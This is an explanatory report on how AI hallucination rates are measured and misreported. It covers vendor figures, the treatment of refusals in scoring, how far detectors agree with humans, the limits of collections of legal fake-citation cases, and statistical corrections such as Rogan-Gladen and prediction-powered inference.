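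One announcement's figure is about claims and the other's is about responses, so they can't be combined to show that hallucinations fell by 85% (0.475 × 0.32 = 0.15). Neither figure is a rate, so a drop of 68% could be from 30% of responses to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%, and a user would notice the first much more.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged an error, measuring whether the new response contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. The second measure is easier to judge because the judge only has to look for one known mistake, but it can't reveal new ones. OpenAI reports that Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI kept the flagged-conversation test in its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

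Testing on flagged conversations from earlier models can favour a new model. Suppose two models each err on 5% of prompts, but on different ones. A test using only the prompts the older model got wrong would make the newer one look far better, although they are equally reliable overall. The size of this effect for Astra depends on which earlier models the conversations came from.

Anthropic relies more on short factual questions with known answers. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the company also reports a net score of correct minus incorrect answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In Anthropic's tests of questions with false premises,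 Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80% of the time, compared with 57% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Short questions are easy to grade, but results on them are weak evidence about long answers, where a model can get the main point right and still cite a nonexistent source in the last sentence.

The software company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard that measures whether models stick to a text they are given. Models summarise supplied documents, and a detector checks each summary against its document. A model that sticks to the text can do well even if it knows few facts. Adding information learned in training can lower a model's score even when the information is true, so a model that scores highly on AA-Omniscience may do badly here.

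### How tests treat refusals

A model's error rate depends on how the evaluator counts refusals, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA results, and that choice can change which of two models looks better. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 75 right and 20 wrong, and declines 5. The second gets 20 right and 10 wrong, and declines 70. The second model has the lower error rate over all questions (10% versus 20%) but the higher error rate over the questions each model attempted (33% versus 21%).

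| Measure | Bold model | Cautious model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 75% | 20% | Bold |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 20% | 10% | Cautious |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 21% | 33% | Bold |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 13% | Cautious |
| Correct minus wrong | 55 | 10 | Bold |

The three rates of wrong answers could all be called a "hallucination rate", but they rank the models differently. Artificial Analysis divides by the number of questions not answered correctly, which is how GPT-5.5's rate on AA-Omniscience reached 86%. This measure is useful for finding out what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it is a poor guide to how many false answers a user will get, since the bold model's 80% is a share of only 25 questions.

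On a deliberately hard set of questions in 12 languages, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% incorrectly and responded that it was unsure on 55.2%. Its error rate was therefore 12% on all questions but 27% on those it attempted.

Refusals can also improve a score on summaries. Suppose a model summarises 1,000 documents and hallucinates in 100 of the summaries, including 80 of those for the 200 hardest documents. If it declines those 200, its hallucination rate on the rest drops from 10% to 2.5%, although it hasn't become better at summarising. Vectara publishes the share of documents that each model summarised next to its hallucination rate, so readers can check for this.

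OpenAI argues that tests which only count correct answers encourage models to guess, and proposes scoring that penalises confident errors and gives some credit for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average, so it scores better than abstaining only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the chance must be above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, above 75%.

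Anthropic's net score subtracts one point for each incorrect answer. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1 would therefore rank higher on accuracy alone, but its net score is slightly lower, so incorrect answers must have increased a little more than correct ones.

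The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong answer about a drug dose is far more harmful than one in a pub quiz, so the penalty k should be higher. Publishing the counts of correct, wrong and declined answers lets readers apply whichever penalty suits them.

### How often detectors agree with people

All these rates depend on the detector being right. Kulkarni and colleagues tested six sets of metrics on four datasets and 37 language models, and compared the metrics with human labels where these existed. The table shows how closely the metrics agreed with human labels on five sets of responses. GPT-4 and Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, give yes-or-no answers, so the researchers used a version of F1 for them and a different score for the rest. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but random guessing would get about 0.5 on either.

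| Detector | Average | Worst set | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Combination of five detectors | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Q² (questions and answers) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Critic (dialogue classifier) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| K-BertScore (similarity to the source) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| UniEval (factual consistency) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Most of these detectors do well on some datasets but no better than chance on others. Critic scored 0.74 or more on three dialogue sets from one benchmark, but 0.49 and 0.53 on sets from another. Testing it only on the first benchmark would have made it look more reliable than it is.

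Kulkarni and colleagues also found that a useless detector can look good when most responses are hallucinated. On two such sets, UniEval and K-BertScore labelled every response as hallucinated, so they were usually right and agreed with better detectors. If 80% of responses contain a hallucination, a detector that flags everything is right 80% of the time, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

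The choice of detector can change which model looks better. Some of Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. K-BertScore gave these models low scores because a refusal has little in common with the reference, while GPT-4 and Critic gave them high scores.

This is good evidence against using an untested detector, but weaker evidence about today's best judges, because GPT-4, the most consistent of the group, is now an old model. The tests also covered only dialogue and question answering.

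Cherif's results are worse still, though they come from 600 answers by very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Cherif measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so random guessing would get 0.5. The best method, self-evaluation, reached only 0.688, and comparing repeated answers reached 0.638. Three of the six methods, including semantic entropy and an LLM judge, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones. Hallucinations were also 37 times as common in one subject as in another, which makes results pooled across subjects hard to interpret. Anyone who plans to use these methods on a small model should first check that hallucinated answers tend to get higher scores than correct ones.

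The study by Liu and colleagues better shows how current judges perform. They compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol on 9,852 items. They also tested a cascade, in which the strongest decision model passes its lowest-confidence items to another model. The scores are balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

| Type of error | Best decision model | gpt-6-sol | Best cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
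| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Fabricated or unverifiable | 82.7% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| Conflicts with or lacks support in the source | 82.7% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 77.1% | 73.3% |
| Violates the instructions | 71.1% | 78.9% | 71.8% |

For the first three types, the cascade matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of the cost. The researchers chose the cascade's settings using the same items they tested it on, which inflates its scores, but the scores were at most about half a point lower in a check on held-out items. The judges had no web search, so their results on the first two types depended on what they had learned in training.

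Decision models did worse on self-contradictions and instructions, where a judge has to compare distant parts of a text or check several constraints. One decision model, jev, missed 81% of the contradictions in a set of step-by-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping the more expensive judge for these two types.

A judge's stated confidence is only a rough guide to which verdicts need a human check. gpt-6-sol gave a probability of at least 90% for 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. A team that had people review only the remaining verdicts would miss those errors. The other judges, except gpt-6-luna, were less overconfident overall, but confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones well for any of them.

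Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can also make opposite mistakes. On the 2,675 responses with source texts, gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of hallucinated responses and flagged 28.8% of sound ones, while the decision model pplx missed 31.5% and flagged 3.2%. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 35% of these responses, but counting flags would give a rate of 52% with gpt-6-sol and 26% with pplx.

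## Can collected examples support a rate?

A detector's count can be far off, but researchers at least know how many responses the detector checked. A case collection usually lacks that number, and it contains only the errors that people noticed and reported.

### Why a count isn't a rate

A hallucination enters a collection only if the model makes the error, someone notices it, someone verifies it, and someone reports it where the collector will find it. Suppose a model has N conversations, a share h of them contain a hallucination, and a share r of those hallucinations get noticed, verified and reported. The expected number of cases is then

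cases = N × h × r

The collector knows only the number of reported cases. The share of hallucinations that users report, r, can easily be tiny. If users notice 10% of hallucinations, verify 20% of those they notice and report 5% of those they verify, r is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 1,000.

Here is what happens when that share applies to two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
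| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Hallucination rate | 1% | 5% |
| Conversations with a hallucination | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Cases in the collection | 10 | 5 |

B's rate is five times A's, so comparing A's ten cases with B's five would wrongly suggest that A is worse. A has more cases only because more people use it.

If both developers published their number of conversations, a reader could calculate 10 reported cases per million conversations for A and 50 for B. The ratio between these rates is right, but only because users report the same share of errors for both models. The rates themselves are far too low, since 10 per million is 0.001% and A's true rate is 1%.

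People probably report a larger share of some types of error than of others. Suppose a model produces 9,000 wrong dates and 1,000 invented books. Few people check dates, so users report one in 3,000 of the wrong ones. People discover an invented book when they try to buy it, so they report one in 100. The collection then has 3 wrong dates and 10 invented books. Invented books make up 77% of the collection but only 10% of the model's errors.

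Language can have the same effect. Suppose a chatbot hallucinates in 2% of 1,000,000 English conversations and 10% of 50,000 Icelandic ones. If users report one English error in 1,000, the collection has 20 English cases. If the collector doesn't read Icelandic and hears of only one error in 10,000, the expected number of Icelandic cases is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance of finding none. Dividing by the number of conversations gives 20 cases per million in English and an expected 10 per million in Icelandic, so the chatbot appears to hallucinate half as often in Icelandic, although its actual rate there is five times higher.

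The consequences of an error also affect whether it becomes public. In almost 90% of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed for *RealHarm*, the main harm to the company was damage to its reputation. It was financial loss in only two. They say their reliance on public reports probably influenced this result. Journalists write about embarrassing chatbots, but a company that refunds customers after wrong answers has little reason to tell anyone.

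### How often do users notice?

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether users notice failures. It uses WildChat, a public set of over a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their conversations without their names. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then randomly sampled 100,000 of the remaining English conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled whether something had gone wrong in each conversation and whether the user had shown any sign of noticing. It found failures in 62,557 conversations.

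| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible (the user gave no overt sign of a problem) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

A collector who relied on complaints within conversations would therefore miss about four failures in five.

The 79% figure probably overstates how many failures users missed, though. In 63% of all conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Even there, some users may have noticed an error and said nothing, or discovered it after the conversation ended.

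The failures also include many problems other than hallucination. Of the eight types, the closest to hallucination is the "confidence trap", in which the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. The most common is the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly, though some of those users may have left because they had what they needed.

A model assigned the labels, and the published agreement figures compare its labels with those of another model, GPT-5.4. For the failure labels, kappa was 0.84 when both models worked from the same short report of signals in each conversation, such as frustration, and 0.62 when they read the conversations directly. The shared report probably explains some of the higher agreement, and neither figure measures how well the models agree with people.

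Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is almost inevitable when the user never gets to reply.

The results by subject suggest that users are more likely to notice errors in some subjects than in others. Visible failures were most overrepresented in software development, where users can run the code and see it fail. A collection of user complaints would therefore probably contain too many coding errors and too few errors from subjects where mistakes are hard to spot.

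### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings are a good test of these arguments because researchers have both a large collection of examples and measured error rates. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their claims, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. In the first high-profile case, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up.

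The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings. It grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May to 2,334 on 23 November, when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. He warns that it doesn't cover the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. An invented citation gets in only if the person filing it misses or ignores the problem, a judge or opponent catches it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. He told Robert that the database covers the United States particularly well because court information is easier to get there. The database therefore can't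 show that American lawyers submit fake citations more often than other lawyers.

Even lists of cases from the same country differ. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared Charlotin's US cases with the cases that the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had marked with a warning by early June.

| List | Federal cases | State cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
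| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Charlotin's list has only 12% more federal cases than Westlaw's but more than twice as many state cases. Small changes in procedure can also affect such counts. The librarian who made the comparison had a search alert for Westlaw's warning, but the alert stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording. All three lists also leave out fake citations that nobody caught.

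Charlotin told Robert that he started the database to find out whether, and to what extent, hallucinations were an issue. He has concluded that they aren't a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That is a reasonable view of how many cases courts have dealt with publicly, but a much weaker claim about how often filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many cases are missing from the database.

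*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, a ratio of about one in 42,000. The ratio is accurate for documented cases, but it isn't a hallucination rate. Suppose people used AI to draft filings in 2% of the 40 million cases, and courts caught one in 20 of the cases with fake citations. Both assumptions are guesses, but under them the same 955 cases would imply about 19,100 affected cases out of 800,000, or 2.4%, which is a thousand times Clio's ratio.

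Charlotin's counts for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. He may be right, but the count could also fall because people use AI less for filings or check its output more carefully, or because courts catch a smaller share of the errors. In February, a federal appeals court said the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law (cited in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder to discover than a case that doesn't exist.

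Some of the decline is probably due to delays in adding decisions to the database. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, the quarterly counts include only about 700 decisions from that period. The other 175 or so would be older decisions that Charlotin added late, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

### What tests of legal tools found

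The newest study with measured rates for legal research systems, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026), tested eight systems that search a legal text and then have a language model answer from the passages they find. The 317 questions covered the EU's data protection law in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French. Depending on the system and the law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. Such claims made up between 1.2% and 17.9% of all claims.

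The low end of the range by answer is uncertain. Das and colleagues also give a strict rate, which counts only contradicted claims and so shouldn't exceed the ordinary rate, but it does in 5 of the 16 combinations of system and law. The system with an ordinary rate of 8.3% has a strict rate of 16.6%. Perhaps they used different references for the two rates.

The researchers also built these systems from models such as GPT-5 and Llama 3.1, so the results don't describe products that lawyers buy. In *Hallucination-Free*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. But LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that this work dates from 2024, before the companies released their newer assistants, Protégé and CoCounsel. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), evaluations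 of legal AI generally appear slowly, cover different tasks and quickly become outdated.

These rates and Charlotin's 2,334 cases come from different stages. The tests count errors before anyone has checked the answers, while the database counts errors that got past the person filing and were then caught. Researchers can't use the database to tell whether a tool errs in 8% or 48% of its answers, or the tests to tell how many of the errors reach a court.

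*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports both a measured hallucination rate and a count of filings. The researchers wrote 92 prompts asking for documents like those that courts had flagged, and gave them to eight models that had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference.

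About 25% of the early GPT-3.5 models' citations were hallucinated. The rate dropped to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Meanwhile, the cumulative number of known court filings with fake citations kept growing, so someone who judged ChatGPT by those cases would have missed the twentyfold drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

A model's hallucination rate also depends on who asks the questions. Das and colleagues found that questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those typical of civil officers or ordinary citizens. About 60% of Charlotin's US cases involve people without a lawyer, according to UNC Law Library, so a test that uses only lawyers' questions may underestimate how often those people get hallucinated answers.

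Systematic tests can have selection problems too. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the legal technology company vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. vLex said the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools, and that may fully explain its withdrawal. But if vendors can leave after seeing a poor result, the published average will overstate how well the products perform. Readers can check for this if the report lists every vendor that entered.

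### When a collection is enough

Defenders of collections can reply that many decisions don't require a rate. Over 2,000 court rulings from dozens of countries are enough to show that invented citations keep appearing in filings. A collection also gives a lower bound, since the true number of cases can't be smaller than the number confirmed.

The lower bound holds only if the entries are real and distinct. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected and disputed cases and counts research entries, which aren't always separate judgments, so it supports a lower bound somewhat below 100. Lee also classifies 64% of the entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers, but warns that these figures don't give comparative error rates. A researcher would need to know how many filings each group makes with AI to calculate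 those rates.

A collection can also be enough to justify action. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's rules so that filers must verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The rule makes sense whether 0.1% or 10% of filings contain a fake citation, because people should look up the cases they cite anyway.

Whether a collection of cases can justify a remedy depends partly on whether the remedy has a one-off cost or a cost for every filing. If each of the 1,058 US cases wasted at least $1,000 of other people's time, a one-off change to court software that prevented half of a similar number of future cases would save over $500,000. The change would be worth making at a cost of $100,000, and any uncaught cases would only strengthen the argument for it. If the remedy is instead a $20 check on every AI-assisted filing, and each fake citation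 it catches saves $1,000, the check pays for itself only if more than 2% of those filings contain a fake citation. A collection can't show whether they do.

A collection is enough to show that a harm recurs, or to justify a remedy when the documented cases alone warrant one. It isn't enough to determine which of two models to choose, whether a model has improved, or which type of error is most common. It can, however, be used to study the cases themselves. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used Charlotin's database to study the lawyers involved, although any such analysis describes only lawyers who got caught.

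### From examples to an estimate

The simplest way to move from examples to a rate is to label a random sample. A company could list every conversation its chatbot had in March, pick 50 with a random number generator, and have someone check each one for hallucinations using a written rule. At ten minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours. The 50 have to come from all the conversations, because a sample of complaints would have the same selection problem as collected examples.

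Even if the checker finds no hallucinations, the true rate may be above zero. The earlier formula for finding rare types of error gives an upper bound on it. For a sample of 50, the 95% upper bound is about 6%, because at that rate the sample would have only a 5% chance of containing no hallucinations. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

If the checker finds 5 hallucinations in a sample of 50, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. The lower end is the rate at which a sample of 50 would have a 2.5% chance of containing 5 or more hallucinations, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have the same chance of containing 5 or fewer.

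| Sample size | Upper bound if there are no errors | Interval if 10% have errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 7.5% to 13.0% |

A sample of 50 conversations gives a wide interval for the hallucination rate, but a collection of examples gives none, whatever its size. The sample is enough to reject a claim that a chatbot hallucinates in half its answers. It is too small to distinguish model A, with a rate of 1%, from model B, with a rate of 5%, because a checker would expect to find 0 or 1 error from A and 2 or 3 from B. Researchers need roughly 300 conversations from each model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between those rates.

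Random samples are also inefficient for very rare errors. If only one court case in 42,000 had a filing with a fake citation, researchers would have to check about 126,000 random cases for a 95% chance of finding one.

### What counts as a legal hallucination?

Even with random sampling, an error rate depends on what is counted. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabrications of case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. Only the fabrications would clearly count under the definition that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson used to measure ChatGPT's error rate. A broader definition that includes all three types gives 18 errors, which the database counts as one case.

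*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a broad definition, under which a legal claim fails if the cited authority doesn't support it for the relevant place, date and court. In an example LLRX quotes from the study of commercial tools, Lexis+ AI described a legal rule as still valid and cited the case that had overruled it. This counts as a failure under the broad definition, but a check for nonexistent cases would have missed it because the citation was real.

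The broad definition is closer to what a judge cares about, but it is harder to apply. The labels in current collections are informal, and Charlotin calls including some unconfirmed cases a "judgment call". Researchers still need to test a shared definition, for example by having two lawyers independently label the same 50 filings. The researchers should report agreement (kappa) separately for whether each cited case exists and whether it supports the claim, because lawyers will probably agree much more often on whether a case exists.

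## Can an imperfect detector's count be turned into a rate?

If researchers know how often a detector makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from the number of flags to the hallucination rate.

### Why the flagged share is biased

The detector from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If it scores 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are hallucinated, it flags 80 of the hallucinated outputs and 90 of the 900 sound ones. The flagged share is therefore 17%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

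If h is the true rate, then on average

flagged share = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

For this detector, the formula gives:

| True rate | Flagged share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 45% |

The detector overcounts when hallucinations are rare, because there are many sound outputs it can flag by mistake, and undercounts when they are common. At a true rate of one in three, the false flags and the missed hallucinations cancel out, and the count is right by chance. The flagged share also understates improvement. It falls by only about a fifth when a model halves its true rate from 10% to 5%.

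High agreement with people doesn't rule out this bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge which agrees with people on a share r of outputs can still overstate or understate the true rate by up to 1 − r. With 95% agreement, the share of outputs it flags could be 5 percentage points too high for one model and 5 too low for another, so two models whose true rates are less than 10 points apart could be ranked in the wrong order.

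Researchers often report high agreement and then run statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice and found that it produces too many false positives, meaning differences that don't exist. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was worst when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers often call "almost perfect".

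### The Rogan-Gladen correction

To get the true rate, first collect the terms with h in the formula above:

flagged share = h × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Then solve for h:

h = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the detector flags 17% of outputs, the estimated true rate is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%. The top of the fraction subtracts the 10% that the detector would flag even if every output were sound. The bottom is how much the flagged share rises as the true rate goes from 0 to 100%. If the detector flagged outputs at random, the bottom would be zero and no correction would be possible.

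Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the share of correct answers, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and their "specificity" is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The two definitions swap when estimating a hallucination rate. Forgetting the swap in the example would give an accuracy of 104%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) avoids this confusion by writing the formula for a failure rate. It subtracts the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) from the flagged share, then divides the result by the true-positive rate (sensitivity) minus the false-positive rate.

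The correction can produce the same rate from judges that make opposite mistakes. In the earlier comparison, gpt-6-sol flagged about 52% of responses and pplx about 26%. Correcting each count with that judge's error rates gives 35% for both, the same as the human labels. The three figures have to match because the error rates come from the same responses, but the example shows how large the adjustment can be.

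Correcting for a detector's errors matters most when the rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same criticism. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for those error rates turns a raw rate of 5% into about 2%, but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged. The corrections didn't alter the study's main conclusions.

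Lee and colleagues also extend the method to more than two labels. A researcher who wants separate rates for fabricated and inconsistent errors needs to know how often the detector gives each label to outputs of each true type. With "sound" as the third label, there are nine probabilities, and the researcher needs enough human-labelled examples of each true type to estimate the three that apply to it.

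### How uncertain is a corrected rate?

Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. If f is the flagged share among n scored outputs, and the calibration set has m₁ hallucinated outputs and m₀ sound ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + h² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

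With 1,000 scored outputs and a calibration set of 100 hallucinated and 100 sound ones, the standard error of the estimated rate is 4.3 percentage points, and the simple 95% interval runs from about 2% to 18%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 82% of the variance because nine in ten outputs are sound, so a small change in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the number of flags.

| Scored outputs | Hallucinated outputs in calibration set | Sound outputs in calibration set | 95% interval |
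|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.7% to 18.3% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 2.4% to 17.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.8% to 14.2% |

Labelling 900 more sound outputs halves the interval, while scoring a hundred times as many outputs hardly narrows it, so the number of human labels is still the main limit on precision.

Lee and colleagues use a slightly different interval that works better with small samples because it adds a few imaginary labels of each kind before calculating. For the first row of the table, it runs from 0% to about 17%. They tested it in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 accuracy levels, with 1,000 scored answers and 200 human labels. Their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw scores almost never did, except at the few levels where the judge's mistakes roughly cancelled out.

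They also suggest how to divide a fixed number of labels. Restated for hallucinations, the number of hallucinated outputs for each sound one should be about

f/(1 − f) × √[(1 − sensitivity)/(1 − specificity)]

In the example this ratio is 0.29, so the 200 labels should cover about 45 hallucinated outputs and 155 sound ones. This split reduces the margin of error from 8.3 points to 7.1. Researchers don't know the detector's error rates at the start, so Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them from a pilot of, say, 10 outputs of each kind.

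At a true rate of 10%, finding 45 hallucinated outputs means labeling about 450 random ones, because an annotator has to label an output to find out which kind it is. It may be better not to use the detector. If people label 200 random outputs and find hallucinations in 10%, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points, about half the margin of the corrected count.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected count is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and scoring is practically free, it is more precise only for true rates between about 17% and 83%. At 95%, the range widens to 6% to 94%. Below about 85%, human labels alone are always more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough for the correction to help, although GPT-4.1-mini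 was on another benchmark. The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore a poor use of new labels when hallucinations are rare, but it is more attractive when a suitable calibration set already exists.

### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Researchers have people label a random sample of the outputs and measure how far the detector's count is off on that sample. They then subtract that error from the detector's count on the rest.

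Suppose people label 200 random outputs and find 24 hallucinations (12%), while the detector flags 38 of the same outputs (19%). It overcounts by 7 points. If it flags 17% of the other 1,000 outputs, the PPI estimate is 17% − 7% = 10%.

With a poor detector, this can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the detector a weight λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged share in the unlabelled outputs − flagged share in the labelled sample)

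With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the detector has no effect. Researchers choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.37 for this detector. The estimate is then 12% + 0.37 × (17% − 19%), or 11.3%. The detector flagged a larger share of the labelled sample than of the rest, so the sample probably contained a larger share of hallucinations too, and the method slightly lowers the 12% rate from human labels.

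Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all these methods. For a true rate of 10%, the example detector and 200 random human labels, the formulas give these 95% margins, in percentage points:

| Method | 1,000 scored outputs | 100,000 scored outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.0 | ±6.2 |
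| PPI | ±5.1 | ±4.5 |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 | ±3.4 |

Chen and colleagues proved that with large random samples, PPI is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and the gap can be much larger when the judge is weak. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges to estimate how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with human labels for about 40 to 50 comparisons per pair. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which made the Rogan-Gladen intervals nearly useless for a win rate that can only be between 0% and 100%.

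Even PPI++ reduces the need for human labels only modestly. In the example with 1,000 scored outputs, 200 human labels with PPI++ are about as useful as 270 without it. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no method of removing bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. This limit is a serious problem for companies that want to use an older model to check a newer one.

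As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends combining a judge with human labels if the squared correlation between the two is at least 0.4. At that level, each human label combined with the judge is as informative as about 1.5 human labels alone. Below 0.2, the judge is too poor to use. The example detector reaches only 0.31 because hallucinations are rare. If half of the outputs were hallucinated, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 0.49. Arawjo's software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels.

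PPI requires labeled outputs from the same population as the outputs being measured. The Rogan-Gladen correction only requires the detector to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. Suppose the calibration set was built so that half of its outputs are hallucinated. If people flag 50% of it and the detector flags 45%, PPI would add 5 points to the detector's count of 17% and give 22%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 10%. A correction based on precision, like the one ul Islam and colleagues used in their study of 30 languages, has the same weakness as PPI.

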